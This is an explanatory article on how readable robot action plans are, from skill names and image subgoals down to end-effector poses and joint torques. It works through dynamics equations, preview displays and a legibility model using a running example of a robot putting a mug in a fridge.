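# Interpretability of robot action plans: what people can check in skill names, image subgoals, end-effector poses and joint torques

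## What a robot action plan contains and what it means to check one

A robot action plan describes what a robot is about to do. For a robot arm, the plan can be the name of a behaviour ("open the fridge"), a generated picture of the intended result, a target position for the hand, or a list of turning forces for the motors. These forms, called action representations, differ in their level of abstraction, meaning how much detail of the movement they leave out. They range from a behaviour's name, which leaves out nearly all of the detail, to a list of turning forces, which leaves out very little.

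A robot action plan is interpretable to the extent that a person can read it and learn how the robot will behave. An operator might need this to stop the arm in time, and an engineer might need it to find out afterwards why a glass broke. They may well be reading different records of the same movement, since a modern robot often produces several at once.

Suppose a robot with one arm has to put a mug in a fridge. Because it can't open the door while holding the mug, it must open the door first, then pick up the mug, place it on a shelf and close the door.

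### From an instruction to motor commands

A policy is the program that chooses the robot's next action from what the robot senses. It is now usually a trained neural network. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a survey of robots that take instructions in words, uses the standard notation π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. For the mug robot, s would contain the camera images and current joint angles, and a would be the next small arm movement.

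A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, also require it to build on at least one large vision or language model. They count a system as a VLA whether it outputs motor commands or writes its plan in words for separate controllers to carry out.

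A robot converts an instruction into motor commands in several steps. A planner, often a language model, splits a task like "put the mug in the fridge" into skills, which are named, reusable behaviours such as "pick up the mug". Some systems then generate an image subgoal, a picture of how the scene should look a short time ahead, such as the fridge door ajar with the gripper on its handle. The policy then computes an end-effector pose, the position and orientation of the hand in space. A geometric calculation called inverse kinematics finds joint angles that would put the hand there. Finally, a fast low-level controller compares those angles with the measured ones and sets the joint torques, the turning force of each motor in newton-metres, to reduce the difference. Not every robot has every stage, and some policies output joint angles directly.

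Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that has nearly all of them. A separate high-level policy, or a person, supplies a line of text such as "open the fridge door". An image generator turns that text and the current camera view into subgoal pictures. It makes a new set whenever the text changes or four seconds have passed. The VLA then outputs a chunk of 50 actions, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer chunk. Most of the robots run at 50 actions a second (50 hertz, or Hz), so they switch every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A word in the prompt sets whether the actions are joint commands or hand poses. Inverse kinematics converts hand poses into joint commands, and a simple feedback controller drives the joints.

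Other systems run at different rates. *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's own account of how it controls its humanoid robot, gives 200 Hz for joint targets and 1,000 Hz for the lower-level actuator commands. Large VLAs can be far slower. Yao and colleagues list 1 to 3 Hz for Google's RT-2 and 3 to 6 Hz for the open model OpenVLA, while planners built on very large language models need seconds for each proposal. Roughly, then, a new skill name arrives every several seconds, a new image subgoal every few seconds, hand poses and joint angles 1 to 200 times a second, and torques up to about 1,000 times a second.

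These rates are design conventions. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the documentation for a common research arm, a programmer can control the arm with torques, joint positions or hand poses, all at 1,000 Hz.

Anyone reading the numbers still needs to know the control rate, because the same list of actions can move the arm different distances at different rates. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that varies the hardware set-up around a VLA, reports a replay of eight actions that a version of OpenVLA output for picking up a bowl. They moved the hand 4.77 cm at 20 Hz and 17.36 cm at 5 Hz. Each action was a displacement from the arm's position at that moment, and the arm had four times as long to follow it at the slower rate.

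The rate of the numbers is also a poor guide to how often the policy observes the scene. In the same benchmark, that version of OpenVLA runs once per eight actions, or every 400 milliseconds at 20 Hz. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) distinguishes a high-frequency trajectory from a high control frequency, which requires a bounded time from stimulus to reaction. If someone nudges the mug just after the policy has observed the scene, the next few poses may still aim at where the mug was.

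### Two questions about one movement

A person standing beside the robot, with the plan on a screen and a stop button within reach, might ask what the robot is doing now, such as which way the hand is moving, how fast, and how hard the gripper is squeezing. They might also ask what the action will achieve, such as whether the mug will end up standing on the shelf with room for the door to close.

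Philosophers noticed this split before roboticists did. In *Action representations in robotics*, Zech, Renaudo and colleagues (2018) retell Donald Davidson's example of a woman who flips a switch, and by doing so turns on a light, illuminates a room and accidentally alerts a burglar. She makes one movement, and all four descriptions of it are true. The mug robot's movement also has several true descriptions: its elbow joint straightens, its hand moves 20 cm forward, the mug lands on the shelf, and perhaps a milk carton behind it tips over. A log of joint angles records the elbow straightening and a skill name describes placing the mug, but quite possibly nothing in the system records the carton tipping over.

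The answer to one question can be reassuring even when the answer to the other is not. The hand may follow its planned path exactly but leave the mug half over the edge of the shelf, or the arm may deliver the mug safely after swinging past somebody's face.

The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, whom Zech and colleagues discuss, held that people represent actions by their anticipated effects. A stream of torques hardly qualifies as an action representation by that standard, and Zech and colleagues exclude plain controllers from their survey because a controller's target value lacks most of what characterises an action. Someone checking a robot needs a less strict standard, because the joint-level log may be the only record available for some machines.

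### What the policy outputs and what the person sees

The text a person reads on a screen may not be what the policy sends to the robot's arm. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind, a planner asked to pack a suitcase issues an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The vision-language-action model (VLA) breaks this into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and sometimes further into phrases like "move the gripper to the left". It appends this text, which the team calls a thinking trace, to its own input and then outputs low-level actions, which the arm receives as numbers. The developers say that they can inspect planned actions and predict next steps from the traces, but their evidence is qualitative, which is weaker than a measured result.

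Figure's Helix 02 has a similar hierarchy, but people can read much less of it. Its top layer interprets language and passes goals to the layer that computes joint targets. Those goals are latents, which are learned vectors that a person can't read directly. The company illustrates them for readers with sentences such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", but the lower layer receives the vectors, not the sentences.

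In π0.7, the policy receives the readable text along with the overall instruction, the subgoal images, and labels for speed and quality. During training, Ai and colleagues randomly dropped most of these inputs so that the policy could run on any subset of them. As a result, a person who sees "open the fridge door" on the screen cannot tell from the text alone how much of the motion it determined. A stated plan's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what determines the motion, and measuring it takes experiments.

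### Thirty seconds of reading

Suppose the mug job takes 30 seconds and the arm has seven joints. The table shows how many items there would be to read at each level, using illustrative rates.

| Form of the plan | Rate in the example | Items in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torques | 7 joints, 1,000 times a second | 210,000 values |
| End-effector poses and gripper | 7 numbers, 10 times a second | 2,100 values |
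| Image subgoals | one every 2 seconds | 15 images |
| Skill names | one per skill | 4 names |

Three of the seven numbers in the pose row give the hand's position, three give its orientation and one is for the gripper. The four names are "open the fridge", "pick up the mug", "place the mug on the shelf" and "close the fridge". The totals depend on the rate. At the 50 Hz of most π0.7 robots, the pose row would grow to 10,500 values. At the 1,000 Hz that the Franka arm accepts, the six position and orientation numbers alone would come to 180,000.

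It is tempting to conclude that the plan gets easier to check with every row. The count cannot settle that. Ai and colleagues resize each subgoal picture to 448 by 448 pixels, which makes 200,704 pixels, so a single picture holds nearly as many items as the torque log of the entire job. Fifteen of them hold about three million. Yet most people could see at a glance whether the mug in the picture is on the shelf, because human vision groups the pixels into objects without effort. Nothing comparable helps them with a column of torques. (Successive torque values, a thousandth of a second apart, also tend to be nearly equal, so 210,000 overstates how much separate information the log contains.)

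Four skill names, by contrast, take a few seconds to read, though reading them is not enough to check them. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. It also does not specify how hard to pull or how far the door will swing into the room. A person who approves the name approves whatever the skill's controller does about those things, and can judge that only by knowing more about the controller than its name.

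### How two surveys divide the levels

Researchers have not agreed on one list of levels. Zhong and colleagues sort VLAs by action tokens, their term for any guidance that a module of the system outputs in the process of generating a movement. They distinguish eight types, which the table illustrates with examples from the mug job.

| Type of action token | In the mug job |
|---|---|
| Language description | "pick up the mug", or at a finer grain "move the arm forward" |
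| Code | a short program that calls a grasping function and then a placing function |
| Affordance | a mark on the camera image where the gripper can take hold of the mug |
| Trajectory | the path of the hand from counter to shelf, as a series of points |
| Goal state | a generated picture of the mug on the shelf |
| Latent representation | a learned vector that stands for the next stretch of movement |
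| Raw action | commands that the robot can execute directly |
| Reasoning | "the door is shut, so it has to be opened first" |

On this account, most VLAs produce a chain of such tokens, each more concrete than the one before. π0.7 would produce at least three: subtask text, subgoal pictures and actions. Zhong and colleagues say that the choice of token affects interpretability, among other things. They say that language descriptions make human oversight easier, and their summary of limitations lists latent representations as uninterpretable.

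Yao and colleagues divide systems into three levels of action granularity, the resolution of the control signal that the learned part produces. At the skill level, the learned part picks from a stock of behaviours such as "open drawer". At the trajectory level, it predicts waypoints or hand poses. At the level of low-level control, it outputs joint torques or velocities, typically at 100 Hz or more. The levels differ in where learning stops and conventional control takes over. Intermediate products have no level of their own, so subgoal images appear in the survey mainly as a way to specify a task.

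The same output can therefore be classified differently. Zhong and colleagues classify OpenVLA under raw action. Yao and colleagues describe large VLAs as typically pose-based, which would put most of them at the trajectory level, one step above torques. The phrase "raw action" does not necessarily mean motor forces.

Yao and colleagues give two reasons why so many policies output poses rather than torques. Clean torque recordings require accurate force sensing and calibration of every joint, which is expensive, whereas a person steering the arm by remote control produces trajectory data cheaply. Simulators also reproduce friction and motor behaviour badly, so a policy that learns torques in simulation tends to fit the simulator's physics and transfer poorly to a real arm. For most robots with such policies, a person who wants to see the torques has to look in the low-level controller's log.

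## Joint torques and joint angles: why the numbers do not show the outcome

A joint torque produces an acceleration, whereas a mug on a shelf is a matter of position. To get from one to the other, a person has to work through the arm's equation of motion:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + τ_contact

Here q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for their speeds and q̈ for their accelerations. On an arm with seven joints, each is a list of seven numbers. The right-hand side adds the motor torques, τ, to the turning effect of anything touching the arm, such as a shelf under the hand.

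M(q) is the mass matrix, which gives the torque that each acceleration requires. For seven joints it has 49 entries, because accelerating the elbow also takes torque at the shoulder. The entries change with the arm's posture. On an arm with two 0.4 m links, a 0.5 kg mug in the hand adds 0.32 kg·m² of inertia at the shoulder when the arm is straight, and half that when the elbow is bent at a right angle.

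C(q, q̇)q̇ covers the centrifugal and Coriolis effects of the arm's motion. A fast-swinging forearm exerts a torque on the shoulder even if the shoulder motor applies none. A Stanford robotics lecture shows that these effects disappear when the joints stand still. The last term, g(q), is the torque the motors need to hold the arm up against gravity. For a simple arm, it is largest when the arm is horizontal and zero when it hangs straight down.

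Notation varies. Tedrake (2009), in *Robotics Preliminaries*, writes H for the mass matrix. Lynch and Park (2024), in *Dynamics of Open Chains*, combine everything except the mass term, including friction, into one function. The version above omits friction, which is substantial in a real gearbox.

Calculating accelerations from torques is called forward dynamics. According to Northwestern University's *Lagrangian Formulation of Dynamics*, a video lecture, it requires the current joint positions and velocities as well as the torques. A person reading a torque log would therefore need to know:

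- the angle and speed of every joint at the start
- the mass of each link and how it is distributed
- the weight of whatever the hand is holding
- everything that touches the arm, and how hard it pushes

They would then have to add up the accelerations over time to get speeds, and add up the speeds to get angles. They would also have to update the equation at each step, because its terms depend on the joint angles.

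Robots mostly use the equation in the other direction, to calculate the torques needed for a desired motion. This is called inverse dynamics. *Mixed Reality Teleoperation Assistance for Direct Control of Humanoids* (Penco, Momose and colleagues, 2024) describes how the controller of Nadia, a humanoid robot, first calculates joint accelerations and contact forces, then converts them into motor torques. On a robot like this, the torques for the next 30 seconds haven't been calculated yet when an operator wants to approve the plan.

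### One torque, four results

Even for a single joint, a reader can't tell from the torque alone how far the joint will turn. Suppose a motor applies 2 N·m for half a second to a joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m². If nothing else acts on the joint, it accelerates at 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 rad/s². Starting from rest, it turns ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 rad, or about 29°.

The table changes one condition at a time while the motor torque stays at 2 N·m.

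| Situation | Starting speed | Inertia | Torque left to accelerate the joint | Net turn after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint at rest | 0 | 0.5 kg·m² | 2 N·m | 0.5 rad (29°) |
| Joint already turning backwards | −1 rad/s | 0.5 kg·m² | 2 N·m | 0 |
| Load doubles the inertia | 0 | 1 kg·m² | 2 N·m | 0.25 rad (14°) |
| Gravity pulls back with 2 N·m | 0 | 0.5 kg·m² | 0 | 0 |

A joint can move and still have a zero in the last column. The joint that starts at −1 rad/s swings back by 7° in the first quarter of a second, then returns to its starting angle. By then it is moving forwards at 1 rad/s, fast enough for the hand to hit something in front of it.

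When gravity balances the whole 2 N·m, the joint doesn't move. Ignoring the arm's own weight, a full 0.4 kg mug held half a metre out from the joint is enough to do this. Contact can have the same effect. If the hand pushes against a fixed shelf half a metre from the joint, the 2 N·m produces a 4 N push on the shelf and the arm stays where it is. The torque column would be the same whether the robot was holding a mug steady or pushing against a shelf.

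Small errors also build up. If a reader's estimate of the torque is wrong by 0.1 N·m, the predicted angle is off by 1.4° after half a second and by 143° after five seconds, because the error grows with the square of the time. The robot measures its joint angles and corrects as it goes, but someone with only the torque column can't do this. More joints make prediction harder. With its motors off, an arm with two swinging links is a double pendulum, which lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh describe as chaotic. Two nearly identical starts can soon lead to quite different motions.

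### What engineers do read from torques

Engineers still look at torques, mostly to learn about the state of the machine. They can see some of what they are looking for without any integration.

Every motor has a maximum torque. If the rubber seal on the fridge door is stiff, the torque at the shoulder rises as the arm pulls, then stays at the motor's limit while the shoulder angle hardly changes. An engineer who sees both curves together can tell that the motor had reached its maximum torque and that the hand was falling behind its target. The engineer couldn't learn this from the skill name on the screen, which would still be "open the fridge".

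To detect unexpected contact, the engineer, or more often a program, puts the measured motion into the equation and calculates the torque the motors should have needed. Any difference from the measured torque must come from something missing in the model. If holding the mug still should take 2 N·m and the logged torque is 3.5 N·m, something is pushing back with 1.5 N·m, equivalent to a force of 3 N at half a metre. A robot can run this comparison continuously and stop when the difference gets too large.

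However, an engineer cannot tell the cause from the difference alone. A mug that is 150 g heavier than modeled adds about 0.7 N·m at the same joint, and so does a person's sleeve catching on the gripper and pulling with 1.5 N. The engineer would also want the camera footage to tell these cases apart.

Faults often show up as changes in a familiar pattern. If an arm repeats the same motion every day and one joint needs slightly more torque each week, that joint's gearbox may be wearing out. A motor command that produces neither motion nor contact suggests a broken cable or a failed drive. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026), a doctoral dissertation based on about a decade of work with humanoids, lists forces on the environment, motor temperatures and joint faults among the things an operator should be able to see. Calvert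 also wants controller variables logged so that engineers can review them after a run, partly because supervising a live robot is stressful and takes attention. When a task requires the robot to control how hard it presses, the torque record may be the only place to check whether it did.

### From joint angles to the hand

Joint angles are much easier to interpret than torques because they already describe where the arm is, so nobody has to know the masses or add anything up over time. Forward kinematics computes the hand's pose from only the joint angles and the arm's geometry. As Toussaint (2024) explains in his robotics course, the calculation just chains together the transformations from one joint to the next.

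Take an arm that moves in a vertical plane and has two links of 0.4 m. The first angle, q₁, is measured from the horizontal and the second, q₂, from the direction of the first link. The hand is then at

x = 0.4 cos q₁ + 0.4 cos(q₁ + q₂)
y = 0.4 sin q₁ + 0.4 sin(q₁ + q₂)

where x is the distance in front of the shoulder and y the height above it. With angles of (30°, 60°), the hand is at (0.35, 0.60) m. With (90°, −60°), it is at (0.35, 0.60) m as well.

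In the first posture, the elbow is at (0.35, 0.20) m and the forearm points straight up. In the second, the elbow is directly above the shoulder at (0, 0.40) m and the forearm slopes forwards. If a fridge shelf stuck out at a height of 0.3 m, starting 0.25 m in front of the shoulder, the forearm would hit it in the first posture but reach over it in the second. The forearms also differ in direction by 60°, so the wrist would have to turn by different amounts to keep the mug level.

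None of this is easy to see in the numbers. Someone comparing the two pairs would probably guess that the hand had moved a long way. At this distance from the shoulder, a change of only one degree in q₁ moves the hand about 12 mm, which may be enough to catch the mug on the edge of the shelf. The angles also don't show where the shelf is or whether the mug is still in the gripper.

This arm has exactly two ways to reach the point, but a redundant arm, which has more joints than the task requires, usually has infinitely many. A hand pose takes six numbers to specify, so an arm with seven joints has one more than it needs. It can hold its hand still while its elbow swings through an arc, much as a person can move an elbow with a palm flat on the table. Many different sets of joint angles can therefore produce the same hand pose, although each set produces only one pose.

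Joint angles are therefore better to check for some purposes. Calvert's software lets an operator define an arm action either by joint angles or by a hand pose relative to a reference point. He prefers joint angles for postures such as keeping the arms clear of a door frame, since the arm should take the same shape wherever the robot stands. He and his colleagues often adjusted such a posture as a hand pose and forgot to switch it back. When the robot later ran the action from another spot, the arm "would go crazy" as it moved toward a point fixed in the room. They added a small theta symbol to mark actions defined by joint angles, which he considers generally safer to execute.

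### The same trajectory as a ghost arm

A program can easily apply forward kinematics to every row of a joint trajectory and draw the result as a translucent arm, often called a ghost, moving through a picture of the kitchen. The ghost contains the same angles as the numbers, but a person can see immediately that its elbow goes through the shelf. The readability of a plan therefore depends on the display as well as on the level of abstraction.

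A simulator can also integrate torques to draw a ghost of the robot's motion, but it would need the masses, the load and the contacts, and its errors would accumulate.

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, tested how well people can judge motions drawn like this. They asked 32 novices to decide whether the arm of a Baxter robot would hit blocks on a table. Each participant judged the same 14 motions under three conditions:

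- With no display, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.
- On a monitor, they saw a 3D model of the arm's future poses, shaded from light to dark blue in order of time, within a depth-camera scan of the table. They could change the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard.
- Through a Microsoft HoloLens headset, they saw similar blue arms laid over the real robot and table, and could walk around them.

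| Measure | No display | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Average time to judge a motion | not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Reported workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 37.1 | 42.3 | 35.4 |

Rosen and colleagues report that the headset raised accuracy by 16% compared with the monitor, the next best display. This is a relative increase, equal to ten percentage points. They also report a 62% cut in time, but their averages give 38%. The 7.4 seconds saved is 62% of the headset time, whereas a cut should be measured against the monitor time.

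The monitor result suggests that drawing a motion does not always help people understand it. Participants were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than with no display, and many found it cumbersome to steer the virtual camera. When a three-dimensional motion is shown in a flat picture, viewers still have to work out what is in front of what. The headset had a similar problem because it did not hide virtual objects that were behind real ones, so a virtual robot elbow behind the fridge door would have looked as if it were in front.

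None of the conditions showed joint angles as numbers, so the study didn't measure how much a ghost improves on a table of figures. It seems very unlikely that a novice could find a collision in such a table within 12 seconds. The condition without a display always came first, so practice may explain part of the headset's advantage over it. Even with the headset, participants got roughly one motion in four wrong.

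People can feel safer without judging the risk more accurately. *Seeing Thru Walls* (Gu, Cosgun and colleagues, 2021) used a headset to show people a wheeled robot hidden around a corner. When the display also included an arrow for the robot's planned direction, participants' average rating of the collision risk fell from 2.8 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale. This is a modest change in a subjective rating, and all 18 participants saw the conditions in the same order.

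### Previews for people who operate humanoids

Operators of humanoid robots have relied on ghosts for years. Calvert recalls their use in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition for disaster-response robots that ended in 2015. The robot got out of a car through a fixed sequence of motions. A fall would have lost the competition, so his team previewed the next motions before executing them. He recommends checking previews for collisions and for bad inverse kinematics solutions, which would include one that puts an elbow on the wrong side of a shelf. Colouring the ghost arm can also help, for example blue when the robot can reach a posture and red when it can't or barely can.

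On Nadia, the operator makes the first part of a movement and the software works out the rest. Penco and colleagues' interface shows the proposed motion as a ghost robot with its paths drawn in space, and the operator either rejects the motion or accepts it and executes it with a joystick. The interface in *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (2024) also previews upcoming actions with a transparent robot, and it plots in real time how closely the robot is tracking the current action.

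A preview may show only part of the robot. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) describes an interface that lets people with profound motor deficits control a robot with a cursor. A translucent yellow gripper shows where the command under the cursor would send the hand. Once the person gives the command, a green gripper marks the goal until the hand gets there. Calvert's team added a similar preview of the fingers, but their software treats arm and finger positions as separate actions, so it has to search back through the sequence for the latest finger action. If it doesn't find one, it draws no fingers.

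All of these previews show intended motion, and the real motion may differ. Calvert's software can preview a whole behaviour on a simulated robot, but without realistic physics and with objects placed at stored positions instead of detected ones. One of his team's robots, Alex, fell while holding a spring-loaded door open. As it put its weight on one foot, its upper body and the arm on the door shifted, and the other foot caught on the bottom of the door. A preview that leaves out forces could easily fail to show a fall like that.

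A preview of a learned policy's motion can't extend very far ahead, because the policy keeps replacing its plan. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows an operator in a headset the policy's next 30 actions, which is 1.5 seconds of motion at 20 actions a second. The display updates every half second. If the motion looks wrong, the operator takes over, and the corrections later become training data. With five correction episodes per condition, the average success rate was 70.3% for one kind of policy and 76.9% for a VLA, compared with 44.0% and 57.8% under HG-DAgger, an earlier method in which the operator corrects the robot without a preview. The two methods also train the policy differently, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the preview.

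Their headset display accepts joint angles but converts them to hand poses before drawing anything. The operator sees two coloured trails, one for each tip of the gripper, and can follow the mug's path to the shelf, but the trails don't show where the elbow will go.

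## End-effector poses and drawn paths: where the hand will go, but not why

Many policies output only a hand pose and a gripper value, usually as seven numbers, and inverse kinematics computes the joint angles. MolmoAct (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI, uses this format and also draws the hand's planned path on the camera image.

Here is a command that the mug robot might output as it reaches for a mug on the counter. The x axis points to the robot's right, y straight ahead and z up. Distances are in metres and angles in radians.

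| Number | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x | −0.020 | 2 cm to the left |
| y | 0.000 | no movement forwards or back |
| z | −0.005 | 5 mm down |
| Rotation about x | 0.000 | no tilt forwards or back |
| Rotation about y | 0.000 | no tilt to the side |
| Rotation about z | 0.087 | turn 5° anticlockwise, seen from above |
| Gripper | 1 | open |

A person can read this command directly, unlike a torque. The hand will move left and slightly down while turning a little, with its fingers open. At ten commands a second, it will travel at about 0.2 m/s. A simple program can also check such commands, for example by rejecting any that would take the hand below counter height.

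Rotations take more care to read. Turning the hand 90° about x and then 90° about z gives a different orientation from making the same turns in the opposite order, so a reader has to know which convention the robot uses. Small turns are easier to read because their order matters less. If the robot is carrying a full mug and one of the tilt rows adds up to 40°, it is about to spill the drink.

The gripper value also depends on a convention, since some datasets use 1 for open and others use it for closed. The policy's raw output may also look like text instead of numbers. Lee and colleagues divide the usual range of each number into 256 steps and have the model output a rare text symbol for each step. Software has to convert the symbols back into distances and angles before anyone can read them.

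### Absolute and relative commands

The command in the table is relative, meaning it gives a change from the hand's current pose. An absolute command gives the target itself. For example, (−0.10, 0.45, 0.12) is 10 cm to the left of the robot's base, 45 cm in front of it and 12 cm above it.

A person can compare an absolute target with the position of a shelf without knowing where the hand is now, but they need the hand's current pose to tell which way it will move. A relative command shows the direction of movement, but finding the destination requires the starting pose and every command since then. Adding these together may still give the wrong destination if the arm doesn't complete each step before the next command arrives, as the replays at different control rates in LIBERO-RIG showed.

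*MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the successor to MolmoAct, had to combine absolute joint angles with relative hand poses. For training the component that converts motions into symbols, 90% of the data came from three datasets with absolute joint angles and 10% from three older ones with relative hand poses. The prompt for each robot example identifies the kind with a phrase such as "absolute joint pose" or "delta end-effector pose", and a person reading the log needs the same label.

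### Left of what?

A position or direction has meaning only within a reference frame, which is a chosen origin and set of axes. The table uses a frame fixed to the robot's base, but other systems might use one fixed to the camera, the gripper or an object.

Suppose the gripper has turned 90° anticlockwise, seen from above. The x axis of the gripper's own frame now points straight ahead of the robot, so a command of −2 cm along x moves the hand 2 cm back towards the robot. In the base frame, the same command would move it 2 cm to the robot's left. On video from a camera facing the robot, a move to the robot's left appears to go right.

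Spoken or written directions can be ambiguous in the same way. "Left of the mug" might mean left in the picture or to the mug's own left, taking its handle as the front. Fang and colleagues included 100,000 synthetic examples of directions relative to an object's own front in their training data. They say natural data rarely has labels for this distinction.

### What the seven numbers leave out

Even with the right convention and frame, a hand pose does not specify where the elbow will be. The two arm postures in the previous section put the hand at the same point, but one of them drove the forearm into a shelf.

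An end-effector pose also omits force. Suppose a shelf is 30 cm above the base and a command sends the bottom of the mug to 29 cm. The shelf blocks the mug, so the mug presses on it. If the low-level controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 N/m, the force settles at about 5 N. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, it would be about 20 N, but the seven numbers in the command would be the same. A gripper value of "closed" also doesn't show how hard the fingers squeeze or whether they are holding anything.

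Finally, none of the numbers refers to a mug. The hand could be moving towards the mug, towards the glass beside it or past both. And if the hand lifts the mug by 10 cm, the robot might be about to put it in the fridge or just be moving it out of the way of the door.

### Why "move left" is ambiguous

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, argue that low-level actions explain a robot's behaviour poorly because they can leave its goal unclear. For example, if a gripper moves left towards several objects, an observer can't tell which one it is going to pick up. They also suggest that someone in a kitchen may want to know why a robot chose a plate over a bowl, but may not care exactly how it moved to pick up the plate.

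Their alternative is to treat a whole behaviour at a chosen point, such as "pick up here", as a single action. In their grasping task, the robot should pick up cubes, not bowls, and favour colours towards the purple end of the rainbow. It gives every pixel in an overhead view of the table one score for colour and another for shape, then picks the pixel with the highest total. In one example, a point on a blue cube scores 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, a total of 1.073. A point on a red cube scores 0.017 and 0.745, a total of 0.762. A person can see from these scores that the robot will pick up the blue cube, and that the blue cube ranks above the red one because of its colour.

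The argument is plausible, but Lu and colleagues don't test it with people. They measure how often a simulated robot chooses correctly (90.9% of the time in the grasping task) and show examples of the explanations. They didn't ask anyone to watch an arm move left and guess its target, so we can't tell from the study how often people would guess wrong.

The argument is also about explaining why the robot moves, but someone with a hand on the counter to the left of the gripper has good reason to care about "move left", whichever object the robot is reaching for.

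### How an observer infers the goal from part of a path

People usually see more than one step of a movement, and the later steps can resolve the ambiguity. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) model how an observer might work out the goal before the robot gets there, assuming that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. If the robot's path so far would be a large detour on the way to the white mug, the robot probably isn't going there.

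Suppose the hand started at S and is now at Q. The probability that its goal is G is

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

P(G) is the prior, or how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. C is the cost of the path so far. V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to the goal, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost of getting there from the start. The part in square brackets is therefore the extra cost of reaching G by this path instead of the best one. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

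Suppose the gripper starts at (0, 0), with a blue mug at (−30, 5) and a white mug at (−30, −5), all in centimetres. With x and y as before, both mugs are to the left and the blue one is slightly farther from the robot. The mugs have equal priors, and the cost of a path is its length in centimetres.

If the gripper moves straight left to (−10, 0), it is equally far from both mugs, and each has a probability of 50%. This matches Lu and colleagues' example of an ambiguous "move left".

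Suppose it moves to (−10, 3) instead. It has travelled 10.44 cm and is 20.10 cm from the blue mug. The direct distance from the start to that mug was 30.41 cm, so the detour is 10.44 + 20.10 − 30.41 = 0.13 cm. For the white mug, which is 21.54 cm away, the detour is 1.57 cm. Since exp(−0.13) ≈ 0.88 and exp(−1.57) ≈ 0.21, the blue mug's probability is 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.21), or about 81%.

| Start of the movement | Gripper at | Detour if going to blue | Detour if going to white | Probability of blue |
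|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight left | (−10, 0) | 0.20 cm | 0.20 cm | 50% |
| Directly towards the blue mug | (−10, 1.67) | 0 | 0.81 cm | 69% |
| Slightly exaggerated | (−10, 3) | 0.13 cm | 1.57 cm | 81% |
| Strongly exaggerated | (−10, 10) | 4.34 cm | 8.73 cm | 99% |

A less direct path to the blue mug can reveal the goal sooner than the direct one. Dragan and colleagues call a motion predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the goal. In their model, the most predictable path is the one that minimizes a cost function. A motion is legible if observers who don't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. They score legibility by averaging the probability of the true goal over the movement, giving more weight to the early part. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes predictability as inferring the action from the goal,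 and legibility as inferring the goal from the action.

In the example, the slightly exaggerated path is only about a millimetre longer than the direct one, so it makes the robot's goal clearer while remaining almost as predictable. The strongly exaggerated path is more than 4 cm longer, and someone who knew that the robot was reaching for the blue mug would probably wonder what it was doing.

The model's confidence also depends on which goals the observer considers. If there is a jar at (−15, 30), the move to (−10, 10) no longer suggests the blue mug. The model assigns a probability of 96% to the jar and 4% to the blue mug.

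The 81% also depends on how efficient the observer expects the robot to be. If path lengths are in metres instead of centimetres, it falls to 50.4%, because every detour becomes a much smaller number. Path length therefore needs a scale that fits how people judge motion. The 81% is a result of the example's assumptions, not a measurement.

### Experiments on legible motion

Dragan and colleagues' experiments supported their models and confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. In a follow-up, *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had a program adjust paths to make them more legible, with a limit on how unpredictable they could become. In tests with novices, paths within the limit were significantly more legible, but paths beyond it were confusing and left people significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended. This fits the example with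 the jar, where exaggerating too much makes another goal seem more likely.

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also studied people working with a robot on a physical task. The results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made the collaboration more fluent, and that people reported more trust or comfort.

These findings are about robots whose designers planned the motion with an observer in mind. Many VLAs instead learn from recordings of people who were steering an arm by remote control to complete a task, not to signal their intentions. A learned policy might take the direct path or an odd curve that points at the wrong mug.

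A skill name on the screen can help by changing the observer's prior. Suppose the observer has read "pick up the white mug" and is 90% sure the robot will do this. After the move to (−10, 3), the probability of the blue mug rises from 10% to 32%. The observer should still expect the white mug, but has a reason to be ready to press the stop button.

### Paths drawn on the camera image

If people can see the whole path in advance, they don't have to infer the goal from the first 10 cm of movement. MolmoAct draws this path on the camera image before it acts. The model first predicts a coarse depth map of the scene, then the path, and finally the seven-number action. Each prediction depends on the ones before it.

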